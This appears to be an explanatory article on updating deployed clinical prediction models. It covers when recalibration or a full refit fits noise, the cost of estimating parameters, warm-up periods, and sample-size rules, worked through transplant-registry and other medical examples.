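# Updating deployed clinical prediction models without fitting noise: warm-up periods, shrinkage and update frequency

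## How a deployed clinical prediction model is updated

A clinical prediction model is an equation that turns facts about a patient into the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days of hospital admission. Doctors use these probabilities to choose treatments, and auditors use them to compare hospitals whose patients differ in how ill they are. EuroSCORE, for instance, estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. QRISK estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and helps British doctors decide whom to offer statins.

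Developers estimate a clinical prediction model from the records of past patients. Patients, treatments and record-keeping then change, so hospitals sometimes update the model with newer data. These data usually come from far fewer patients than the original data, and they contain chance patterns as well as real ones. An update that fits the chance patterns can make the model worse. This risk depends largely on how much of the model the update changes and how much data supports the change.

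### A small example

Logistic regression is a common form for these models. Take an invented one for death within 30 days of admission, with three predictors:

Z0 = −4.0 + 0.5 × (decades over age 60) + 1.0 × (emergency admission) + 0.8 × (kidney disease)

Emergency admission and kidney disease count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The number −4.0 is the intercept, and 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 are the coefficients. Their sum for a given patient, Z0, is the linear predictor. It is on the scale of log odds, and a fixed formula converts it to a predicted risk:

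p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z0))

An 80-year-old emergency patient without kidney disease has Z0 = −4.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = −2.0, which gives a risk of 12%. Kidney disease would raise Z0 to −1.2 and the risk to 23%. A 60-year-old with a planned admission and no kidney disease has Z0 = −4.0 and a risk of 1.8%. A patient who dies within the 30 days is an "event".

### Why a locked model loses accuracy

A locked model keeps the coefficients it had at deployment. It becomes less accurate with drift, a change over time in the patients, the outcome rate, or the relation between predictors and outcome. In *Updating risk prediction models*, a lecture at the University of California, San Francisco, Feng uses machine-learning terms for two of these, calling a change in the patients "covariate shift" and a change in the outcome rate "prior probability shift".

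If better nursing lowers every patient's odds of dying by the same factor, the intercept of −4.0 is too high but the coefficients are still right. If a new treatment helps only patients with kidney disease, the coefficient of 0.8 is too large but the rest of the model is still right. A change in the mix of patients is harder to attribute to one part of the model. It would not harm a model that contained everything relevant to the outcome, but the predictors in real models usually explain only part of the difference between populations (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*).

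EuroSCORE came to overestimate risk by a wide margin as surgeons adopted less invasive coronary operations and the mix of patients changed, according to Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018) in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*. Its successor appeared in 2012, some 13 years after the original. Changes in laboratory testing can also cause drift. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the data shifted when staff changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The researchers detected no shift at two other hospitals that replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive version.

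The pace of change also varies. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* lists gradual, abrupt, incremental and seasonal changes. Some models hold up well for years. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* followed one score through four successive national populations. It rejects both the assumption that a locked model must decay and the assumption that it will stay stable.

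### The ladder of updates

An analyst who suspects drift can change a little of the model or a lot. The mildest change adds one number, a, to every patient's linear predictor:

Z1 = a + Z0

To find a, the analyst fits a logistic regression to recent patients with Z0 as an "offset", a term whose multiplier stays at 1. The next step up also estimates a common multiplier, b, which stretches or compresses all the coefficients in proportion:

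Z2 = a + bZ0

Both are forms of recalibration. A full refit re-estimates the intercept and every coefficient from the update data alone. The table shows each step applied to the three patients above, using invented estimates.

| Update | Numbers estimated | Age 60, planned | Age 80, emergency | Age 80, emergency, kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model: Z0 | 0 | 1.8% | 12% | 23% |
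| New intercept: Z1, with a = −0.5 | 1 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 15% |
| New intercept and slope: Z2, with a = −0.5, b = 0.8 | 2 | 2.4% | 11% | 19% |
| Full refit, in which only the kidney coefficient moves, from 0.8 to 0.3 | 4 (in general, one per predictor plus the intercept) | 1.8% | 12% | 15% |

Recalibration applies the same rule to every patient's predicted risk. As long as b is positive, patients keep their order from lowest to highest risk, so recalibration cannot correct an individual wrong coefficient. However, it needs only the model's output, so it works equally well on a neural network or any other model whose inner workings the hospital cannot see or alter.

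Some updates fall between recalibration and a full refit. Feng gives a formula that recalibrates Z0 and then adds separate corrections for a few chosen predictors, with one extra parameter to estimate for each. Jenkins and colleagues call this an "individual slopes update" and choose the predictors by a statistical test or expert opinion. Many authors call a full refit "model revision", but Jenkins and colleagues use that term only for an update that also tests new predictors.

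Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found broad agreement on how to choose an updating method. Recalibration is often enough when the new patients differ little from the old. Revision is suitable when the effects of individual predictors have changed, but it needs a larger sample because estimating more parameters increases the risk of fitting noise (overfitting).

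### Measuring whether a model is right

Two of the usual measures are coefficients from the ladder. The calibration intercept is the value of a from fitting Z1 to a set of patients. It is 0 when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high. The calibration slope is the value of b from fitting Z2. It is 1 when the spread of predictions is right, below 1 when high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low, and above 1 when predictions are too close together.

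Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting obstructed coronary arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its predictions were too high and too extreme. Correcting for the intercept alone would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 26%. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

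Measuring calibration and recalibrating are the same calculation, so a model with a new intercept and slope will have a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 on the patients used to update it, whether the update corrected a real problem or fitted noise. Testing whether the update helped requires data from other patients.

The c-statistic measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The coronary model scored 0.69. (For Toronto patients with respiratory disease, the shifts in blood testing lowered it by 0.12.)

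Two further measures, the Brier score and log loss, each combine ranking and calibration in one number, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for none. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If 10% of patients die and a model gives every patient a risk of 10%, its Brier score is 0.09 and its log loss is 0.325. A useful model should score lower on both. The two measures differ most in how they treat confident mistakes, for which log loss rises more steeply. If a patient with a predicted risk of 12% dies, that patient adds 0.77 to the Brier total and 2.1 to the log loss total. If the predicted risk was 1%, the patient adds 0.98 and 4.6.

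A model can rank patients well and still give unusable risk estimates. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two cardiovascular models on 2 million people in the United Kingdom. The models ranked people almost equally well, with c-statistics of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model, but the Framingham version overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2. The guidance that Binuya and colleagues collected recommends considering both ranking and calibration, and some of it treats poor ranking as the more serious problem because recalibration can correct poor calibration.

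### One turn of the update loop

Suppose a hospital deploys the example model in January. For each admission, the hospital stores the prediction and the predictors. The outcome delay is the time between a prediction and when its outcome is known, and here it is at least 30 days. The analyst has to wait the full 30 days for every patient, including those who die early. Otherwise the data would include last week's deaths but not last week's survivors, and the death rate would look too high.

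For some outcomes, the main limit on updating is the delay before they can be observed. Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, worked with a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis. Their first batch of new data paired patient characteristics from 2006 with follow-up to the end of 2011. However often such a model is updated, its newest complete data come from people who entered the dataset five years earlier. Delay also led Subasri and colleagues to look for drift in the predictors and the model's outputs, which are available immediately, rather than wait for deaths to accumulate.

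The designer of the system has to choose several settings before outcomes arrive. The *warm-up period* is the initial stretch, measured in time, patients or events, when the hospital collects data but may not change the model; clinical trialists call it burn-in. The *update interval* is the gap between one permitted change and the next. The *data window* is the stretch of past data used for each change, and it need not match the interval. In the Toronto simulation, an interval of 120 days with a window of 60 days gave the best results. A longer window holds more events but includes older data. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) explains that if an outcome grows steadily more common over a five-year window, a model fitted to all five years will be calibrated to the middle of the window, not its end.

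The analyst then estimates the change. The step chosen on the ladder sets the *number of free coefficients*. The *strength of shrinkage* determines how far the new estimates move back toward their prior values, those in use before the update. If recent patients suggest a kidney coefficient of 0.2 and the prior value is 0.8, shrinkage by half gives 0.5. Bayesian updating applies the same kind of shrinkage as part of the estimation.

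The last step is to apply the *approval rule*, which determines whether the candidate replaces the current model. Tanner and colleagues accept a candidate if it is better on at least one performance measure and not worse on any other by more than a preset margin, for instance 0.01 on the c-statistic. "No update" is always among the candidates. They distinguish a proactive system, which tests candidates whenever new data come in, from a reactive one, which tests them only after the current model's performance has fallen past a threshold or after an outside change, such as a new treatment.

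Releasing an updated model can cause problems even when the new model is better. QRISK changes yearly, and Jenkins and colleagues object that patients' calculated risks then jump on the day of the update although nothing has happened to the patients. The model in use also affects the data used for the next update. If doctors treat high-risk patients more intensively because of a prediction, some of the predicted deaths will not occur, and those patients will appear in the new data to have been at lower risk before treatment than they were.

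### How much updating takes place

Methods for continually updating clinical prediction models exist but are rarely used. Jenkins and colleagues searched three databases for models designed to keep changing over time and found 11 papers describing seven methods. Some methods update in batches, some use Bayesian updating after each new observation, and others treat the coefficients as smooth functions of calendar date. They found none deployed in clinical practice. They considered validation the most urgent problem, because the model may have changed again by the time users hear that a version has passed its tests. In 2021, a commentary from the same group, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, still described such models as rarely used. It attributed this partly to uncertainty about when to update and how much to discount old data, and to a lack of software and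 funding. Binuya and colleagues found plenty of guidance on one-off updates but little on repeated ones.

*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent count. Of 56 models described as in clinical use in publications up to January 2024, 7 (13%) had been updated. Four were recalibrated, two had predictors removed, and the publication on the seventh gave no method. Only one report gave the timing of the update, which came two years after development. Hospitals may well make changes that they don't publish, so 13% could be too low, but the figure doesn't suggest that models are routinely maintained.

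Commercial products are also harder to update because regulators generally expect a device to stay as it was when they authorised it. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve in advance a plan for later changes. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The number of updates made under these plans may be smaller still. In the European Union, an update can trigger a new conformity assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a static model (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*). Models that a European hospital builds for its own use are exempt from that assessment under certain conditions,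 including that no equivalent product is on the market.

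## How an update on few patients fits noise

An update removes some of the error caused by drift, but it adds new error because the hospital estimates the update from a limited number of patients. Log loss puts both errors on the same scale, so an analyst can work out roughly how many patients an update needs before it removes more error than it adds.

### What it costs to estimate a coefficient

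If a hospital could repeat an update on a second sample of patients from the same population, it would get somewhat different estimates. For logistic regression, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, write the variance of the estimates as

var(estimate) = (1/n) × I⁻¹

Here n is the number of patients and I is the unit information, the average information one patient adds. For the intercept, a patient with risk p adds p(1 − p). This is close to p when the event is rare, so information builds up at about the same rate as events. With several coefficients, I becomes a matrix, but the variance is still proportional to 1/n.

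Log loss on new patients is lowest when the estimate equals the true value. Near that point the curve is roughly a parabola with curvature I, so an error of size e adds about ½ × I × e². The average of e² is the variance, 1/(nI), so the expected cost of estimating one number is ½ × I × 1/(nI) = 1/(2n). The information cancels out. The same happens for every further parameter (the intercept and each coefficient count as one parameter each), so estimating k parameters on n patients has an expected cost of about

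k / (2n)

This is a standard large-sample result for maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a logistic regression. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) gives it for statistical models in general. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) also gives the spread around the average. In large samples, 2n times the excess loss follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.

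### When an update pays for itself

The same parabola gives the cost of leaving drift alone. If the true intercept has moved by d and the hospital keeps the old one, the error is d and the extra log loss is about p(1 − p)d²/2. An update that corrects the whole shift breaks even when k/(2n) equals that loss, which happens at

n = k / (p(1 − p)d²)

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) used US lung transplant registry records to update a 15-parameter model of death within a year of transplant. Mortality was 17.8% among the 2007–2009 patients used to build the model and 13.2% among the 2010–2015 patients. The later period averaged 456 patients and about 60 deaths a quarter.

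If the whole fall in mortality came from a lower baseline risk, d is about 0.35, the drop in the log odds of death from −1.53 to −1.88. Keeping the old intercept would then increase the expected log loss per patient by 0.132 × 0.868 × 0.35² / 2, or about 0.007. The table compares this with the expected increase from each update.

| Update | Parameters | Cost with 1 quarter of data | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | Patients needed to break even |
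|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 0 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | – |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 70 |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 140 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.0164 | 0.0082 | 0.0041 | 0.0021 | 1,050 |

The registry gains 70 patients in about two weeks, but their outcomes take a year to arrive. A full refit on one quarter of patients adds more than twice as much error from noise as it removes by correcting drift, and it needs more than two quarters of patients to remove more error than it adds. Based on the chi-squared distribution, about 3% of full refits on one quarter would improve on the locked model, compared with about 99% of new intercepts.

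The break-even points are about 9 deaths for the intercept and 140 for the refit. For a rare outcome, the number of events needed is roughly k/d², whatever the event rate, so a shift half as large requires four times as many patients.

At 1,050 patients the refit only matches the locked model, and updating the intercept alone is still better than both. Re-estimating the other 14 parameters is worthwhile only if the coefficients have drifted too, by enough to add more than 14/(2n) to the loss. Suppose 30% of patients have some condition and its coefficient falls by 0.5. After the intercept is updated, this drift still adds about 0.003 to the loss. Re-estimating that one coefficient as well would be worthwhile after about 170 patients, but re-estimating all 14 would take about 2,300.

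Recalibration can also make predictions worse when there is little to correct. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, ran simulations in which the true risks were known and the population did not change. With 500 development patients and an event rate of 10%, predictions from TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained neural network, were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Re-estimating the intercept and slope on 100 further patients raised the error to 3.5 points. The same recalibration on 500 patients still added 0.4 to 1.1 points of error to most models developed on 3,000.

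Recalibrating on 500 patients worked well in Ebrahim's real data when the drift was large. For sepsis, where the event rate was 4.9% in one population and 19% in the other, recalibrating reduced the estimated error from 12–14 points to about 3.

### What the calculation assumes

The break-even figures ignore the estimation error in the original model, which was fitted to 2,853 patients. This error adds about 15/(2 × 2,853) = 0.0026 to the locked model's loss, which lowers the break-even point for a refit from 1,050 patients to about 770. Updating only the intercept leaves the error in the other 14 parameters in place. If those parameters have not drifted, a refit does better than a new intercept only when the update sample is larger than the original 2,853 patients.

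The calculation also assumes that logistic regression with these predictors describes the risks correctly. If it doesn't, an "effective" number of parameters replaces k, as Mourtada and Gaïffas explain. This number depends on how the model is wrong and can be much larger than k.

The parabola is a good enough approximation for a shift of this size. For a model that gives everyone the same risk, the exact drift loss would be 0.0078 instead of 0.0072. The assumption that the fall in mortality came entirely from baseline risk is more doubtful. Schnellinger and colleagues cite evidence that transplant patients were becoming older and sicker. If so, the risk for a patient with given characteristics fell by more than raw mortality did, and updating was more useful than estimated here.

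The update data must also represent the patients who will be treated next. Outcomes take a year to observe, so even a perfectly estimated intercept will be out of date if risk is still changing.

### Why few events make matters worse

The k/(2n) formula is a large-sample result, and Chardon and colleagues note that it does not show how large the sample must be. With few events, estimates vary more than the formula implies and tend to be too far from zero.

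In the extreme case, maximum likelihood has no finite estimate. Suppose 2% of transplant patients, about 9 a quarter, have a certain complication. If each has a 13% risk of death, there is a 28% chance that all 9 survive. The best fit to that quarter's data would then have a coefficient of minus infinity for the complication, and the model would predict zero risk for every future patient who has it. If one of those patients dies, the log loss is infinite. Software usually stops at a large finite coefficient, which may look like an ordinary estimate.

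Chardon and colleagues call such data "linearly separated". They prove that, for normally distributed predictors and a correct model, the sample size needed to avoid separation grows with the number of parameters and the strength of the predictors. For yes/no predictors, which are common in medicine, the sample size needed also depends heavily on how the effect is spread among them.

In 7 of the transplant registry's 24 quarters, no patient had a rise in creatinine of at least 150%, which was one of the model's categories. A refit on one of those quarters had no data from which to estimate that category's coefficient.

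### Why overfitted predictions are too extreme

A fitted linear predictor is the true linear predictor plus estimation error. The error makes predictions more spread out, but it has no relation to what happens to new patients. If the true linear predictor has variance S across patients and estimation error adds variance N, the calibration slope on new patients is about

S / (S + N)

This is below 1 whenever there is estimation error, so Van Calster and colleagues expect an overfitted model to give predictions that are too extreme.

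Suppose the average risk is 13% and a refitted model has a calibration slope of 0.5. About 24% of patients given a risk of 40% will have the event, as will about 6% of those given a risk of 3%. A surgeon might refuse to operate on a patient in the first group who would probably have done well, and ward staff might send home a patient in the second group whose risk is twice the stated figure.

The same calculation can be done for the transplant model, whose c-statistic of 0.60 implies an S of about 0.13. Fitting 14 coefficients to one quarter's data adds an N of about 0.27, which gives a slope of roughly 0.3. With eight quarters, N falls to about 0.03 and the slope rises to 0.8. Schnellinger and colleagues measured a slope of 0.76 with eight quarters (nearly 500 deaths), close to the approximation, but only 0.02 with one quarter (60 deaths), where the approximation is much too high.

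Statisticians often estimate the slope as 1 − p/χ², where p is now the number of coefficients and χ² measures how much better the model fits than one that gives everyone the same risk. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) show in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* that this estimate is also optimistic when a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients well.

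The slope also varies widely by chance. In one simulation of models with four predictors, using a sample size that gave a median slope of 0.9, only 54% of the models had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Methods designed for small samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Ebrahim used a form of logistic regression that keeps coefficients finite, but the median slope was still 0.53 in one setting with 200 patients and about six events.

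A low slope does not by itself prove overfitting, since drift that weakens the effects of the predictors also lowers it.

### Fresh batches and accumulated data

Suppose the transplant registry refits all 15 parameters every quarter, using only that quarter's 456 patients. Each refit discards the previous estimates, so the expected loss from estimation error is 0.016 every time. After 24 updates over six years, the model is no more precise than it was after the first update.

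If the registry keeps all the data instead, chance errors from different quarters partly cancel. The expected loss from these errors is 0.016 after one quarter, 0.002 after eight and 0.0007 after 24. It averages 0.0026 over the six years, about a sixth of the loss with fresh batches.

For a typical patient with a true risk of 13%, the risk predicted by a model refitted on a single quarter of data has a standard error of about 0.54 on the log-odds scale. One standard error either side runs from 8% to 21%, and the next quarter's refit could give a prediction anywhere in that range or outside it. With eight quarters of data, the range narrows to 11–16%. Re-estimating only the intercept on a single quarter gives a range of 12–15%, so doing this every quarter adds much less noise than a quarterly refit.

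Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, show the same instability in real data. They developed a model of 30-day mortality after a heart attack, with eight predictors, from 40,830 patients. They drew 500 new samples of the same size with replacement from those patients and developed the model again on each. A patient whose original predicted risk was 20% received predictions between 15% and 25% from the new models. When they repeated this starting from only 500 patients and 35 deaths, such a patient's predictions ranged from about 0% to 80%. A hospital that refits its model on a separate small batch at each update gets a new model from a similarly wide range every time.

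Accumulating data reduces noise but, like any long data window, leaves the intercept out of date while mortality is still changing. Accumulation helps most clearly with coefficients that have stayed the same, since re-estimating those on fresh data alone gains nothing.

### Why the update data hide the problem

Maximum likelihood finds the parameters that give the lowest log loss on the update data. The locked model and the recalibrated models are special cases of the full refit, with parameters held fixed or tied together. The full refit's log loss on those data therefore can't be higher than theirs, however few patients there are.

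In large samples, the fitted model's log loss is about k/(2n) lower than that of the true parameters on the update data, and about k/(2n) higher on new patients. The two differences add up to k/n, which *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2023) derives as the basis of Akaike's information criterion, a standard penalty for extra parameters. The next table applies this to one quarter of transplant data.

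| Model | Log loss on the update data, relative to the true parameters | Log loss on new patients, relative to the true parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| New intercept | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| Full refit | −0.016 | +0.016 |

On the update data, the full refit performs best, with an improvement of about 0.024 over the locked model. On new patients, the refit performs worst of the three and the new intercept performs best.

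Ranking measures are misleading in the same way. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model of death within 28 days to samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. The model had four clinical predictors and ten that were pure noise. Fitted to the full data, it had a c-statistic of 0.815. In small samples, the c-statistic measured on the fitting data ranged from 0.7 to almost 1 and was too high on average. Riley and colleagues' heart-attack model also had a slightly higher c-statistic on its own data when developed on 500 patients (0.82) than when developed on all 40,830 (0.80).

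## How much data to collect before the first update

A full refit always looks best on the data used to fit it, so a hospital can't use its performance on those data to judge whether it has enough patients for an update. A warm-up period sets the requirement in advance. The hospital runs the model unchanged until a set date, until it has enough patients or events, or until the data pass a test.

No study appears to have compared warm-up lengths for a deployed clinical prediction model. The argument for waiting before the first update is based on sample-size theory, most of it written for new models, and on related experiments.

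### What happens during the warm-up

The hospital should keep the definitions of the predictors and the outcome fixed, as well as the coefficients, because data collected before and after a change in definition would not be comparable. It should also store each prediction with its date and the predictor values at that time.

Candidate updates can run alongside the live model without doctors seeing their predictions. Each month, for example, the analyst fits a new intercept, a recalibration and a full refit to the data so far, then stores their predictions for the next month's patients. When the outcomes arrive, the analyst compares all the models on these patients, whose data none of them has used. *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023) also scores the current model on each new batch before using that batch for an update. The TRIPOD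 reporting guidance for prediction models advises against updating a model before measuring its performance in the new data, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

Some clinical trials have a similar burn-in period before they start adapting. A Bayesian prior can act as a gradual warm-up because it holds coefficients near their old values while there is little data. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) studies this approach because of the risk of updating too much.

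### Choosing a date or a count

The simplest rule is to collect data for a fixed period. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* studied intensive care models whose predictions were much too close together, with calibration slopes of 2.78 to 3.53. It recommends recalibrating on 6 to 12 months of a hospital's own admissions, then checking calibration every quarter. A full year covers every season. But the precision of an update depends mainly on the number of deaths, and a year might bring 30 at a small hospital and 600 at a large one.

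Waiting for a set number of patients or events allows for this difference, but it can take a long time. *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss* describes a plan to update a model of worsening diabetic eye disease using data from at least 1,810 patients. Each of the three participating hospital trusts receives about 200 referrals a year, so together they would need about three years to reach that number. One trust alone would need about nine.

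Counting events as well as patients is safer. If 3% of patients have the event, a sample of 100 will contain no events about 5% of the time. Ebrahim recorded a recalibration as failed whenever all the patients in the local sample had the same outcome.

### The minimum count for a full refit

Riley and colleagues use three criteria to set the minimum sample for a regression model. Riley and colleagues give these typical thresholds:

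- **Precise overall risk:** the margin of error for the outcome rate is at most 5 percentage points.
- **Little overfitting:** the expected shrinkage factor, which estimates the calibration slope on new patients, is at least 0.9.
- **Little optimism:** the model's apparent fit exceeds its true fit by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Nagelkerke's R-squared).

The strictest criterion sets the minimum. For the overall risk, the number of patients is

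n = (1.96 / 0.05)² × risk × (1 − risk)

This criterion requires 221 patients for a model of acute kidney injury with an average risk of 17.4%. For a model of diabetic foot ulcers with an average risk of 5.9%, it requires only 86 patients, of whom about five would have the outcome. A margin of 5 points is too loose for such a rare outcome, since the estimate could easily be 2% or 10%. A margin of 1 point would require about 2,100 patients. This criterion matters most for a hospital that plans to change only the intercept.

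For a full refit, the overfitting criterion is usually stricter. The estimate of the slope from the previous section, 1 − p/χ², reaches 0.9 when χ² is ten times the number of coefficients. The minimum is therefore

n = 10 × (number of coefficients) / (χ² per patient)

Each patient adds more to χ² when the predictors are stronger or the outcome is more common. The foot ulcer model has three coefficients and an assumed c-statistic of 0.77. Each patient adds about 0.066 to χ², so the minimum is 453 patients, with 27 events. The kidney model has nine coefficients and an assumed c-statistic of 0.78. Each patient adds about 0.176, so the minimum is 511 patients, with 89 events.

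The next table adds the eye disease model and three others. *External validation of inpatient neonatal mortality prediction models in high-mortality settings* calculated the minimum amount of data needed to update a model that predicts newborn deaths. Christodoulou, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models*, did so for models that diagnose ovarian cancer and obstructed coronary arteries.

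| Model | Coefficients | Minimum patients | Events | Events per coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn death | 10 | 323 | 31 | 3 |
| Foot ulcer | 3 | 453 | 27 | 9 |
| Acute kidney injury | 9 | 511 | 89 | 10 |
| Ovarian cancer | 7 | 314 | 104 | 15 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 19 | 1,810 | 293 | 15 |
| Coronary artery disease | 12 | 669 | 294 | 25 |

An old rule of thumb sets the minimum at ten events per coefficient. The minimums calculated here range from 3 to 25, so that rule would be a poor way to decide when to end a warm-up. However, the calculated minimums depend on their assumptions. The minimum for newborn deaths is low because the researchers assumed very strong predictors, with an R-squared of 0.453. If the predictors were weaker in the new patients, 31 deaths would be too few. The researchers had 7,486 deaths, so this made no difference in their case.

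The formulas also assume complete records. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated models with ten predictors, with 10% to 60% of patients missing at least one value. At the usual minimum sample size, the expected calibration slope often fell below 0.9, and some scenarios needed twice as many patients. Dropping incomplete records can raise the number needed much further. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, 68.3% of the records available for updating one model were at risk of exclusion. If that share were dropped, a hospital would need about 5,100 admissions to obtain the study's minimum of 1,619 usable records.

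Simulation can replace the formulas when the planned update is more complicated. *A general sample size framework* (Riley, 2025) proposes a method for any type of model or update. The analyst creates a large artificial population with known risks, draws an update sample from it, applies the planned update and measures how far the updated model falls short of the true model. Repeating this many times at several sample sizes shows how many patients the update needs. Martin and colleagues used this method and added missing values to the artificial data.

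### Precision for individual patients

A model can meet all three criteria and still give imprecise risks for individual patients. Riley and colleagues therefore offer a five-step calculation:

1. List the core predictors. For an update, these include every predictor in the current model. The analyst can add characteristics such as ethnicity to check fairness.
2. Describe how often each combination of predictor values occurs, using existing records or synthetic data.
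3. Specify a "core model" that gives each patient an assumed true risk. An update can use the current model.
4. From these, calculate the unit information matrix I (see the previous section).
5. Calculate the uncertainty in each patient's risk for a given number of patients, or the number of patients needed for a chosen precision.

For a patient with predictor values x, the variance of the linear predictor is

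var(Z) = (1/n) × x I⁻¹ xᵀ

The 95% interval is Z ± 1.96 × √var(Z), converted to the risk scale. Patients with unusual combinations of predictors have wider intervals because the data include few patients like them.

With the minimum of 453 patients, the foot ulcer model's intervals average 8 percentage points wide. But for patients with all three risk factors, who make up 2% of the sample, the interval runs from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every interval to 10 percentage points or less would take 9,126 patients.

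A hospital may not need that much precision. If doctors start preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, patients with all three risk factors will receive it whether their predicted risk is 28% or 70%. Riley and colleagues consider 453 patients adequate for that threshold. They suggest about 1,224 for a threshold of 20%, to reduce wrong decisions about patients whose true risk is 13%.

The kidney example shows how a sample can be large enough overall but too small for one group of patients. Riley and colleagues used data on 20,413 intensive care patients in Boston. Including ethnicity in the model added five coefficients and raised the minimum sample size from 511 patients to 795. The table shows the expected precision with 795 patients. Its last column gives the average probability that estimation error puts a patient on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold.

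| Ethnicity | Approximate number among 795 | Mean width of 95% interval | Probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 575 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Unknown | 87 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Black | 62 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Hispanic | 28 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Other | 23 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Asian | 20 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| All patients | 795 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The overall width of 0.17 mostly reflects the White majority. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it would take a warm-up of about 5,800 patients for Asian patients' intervals to be as narrow as White patients'. A hospital that sets its warm-up by the total count alone could release a refit that is reasonably precise for most patients but very imprecise for a minority. It could instead set a minimum number of patients for each group whose coefficient it plans to re-estimate, and leave that coefficient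 unchanged until the group reaches that number.

The gap appears only when the model includes ethnicity. Without it, the mean interval width with 511 patients was 0.17 for both White and Asian patients. But the intervals measure only estimation error. If Asian patients have a different risk for the same values of the other predictors, a model without ethnicity could give them narrow intervals around wrong predictions.

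### Stopping when the model is stable

With a sequential rule, researchers check the model as data arrive, so they depend less on assumptions made beforehand. Christodoulou and colleagues fit the model to 100 patients, then refit it each time they add 50 more. At each step they estimate overfitting with a bootstrap. They draw a sample of the same size from the data with replacement, refit the model to it, and compare the refitted model's performance on that sample and on the original data. The average difference over 200 samples is the "optimism", which they subtract from the model's apparent performance. A plot of the corrected performance against sample size is a learning curve.

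Under their main rule, the researchers stopped adding patients once the calibration slope was at least 0.9 and optimism in the c-statistic was at most 0.02 on two checks in a row. They repeated the procedure 500 times, adding patients in a different random order each time. The median stopping point was 450 patients for the ovarian cancer model and 850 for the coronary model, compared with calculated minimums of 314 and 669. Lowering the permitted optimism to 0.01 raised the medians to 500 and 1,500.

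Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025) show in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development* that a sample size calculated in advance can be much too small. They developed a six-predictor model of acute kidney injury on the same Boston data. Assuming a c-statistic of 0.78, taken from an earlier study, they calculated a minimum of 342 patients. At 300 patients the corrected calibration slope was only 0.78, and it did not reach 0.9 on two checks in a row until 1,100 patients. The c-statistic in the full data was 0.67. With that value, the original formula would have given 994 patients, close to the 1,100 found sequentially.

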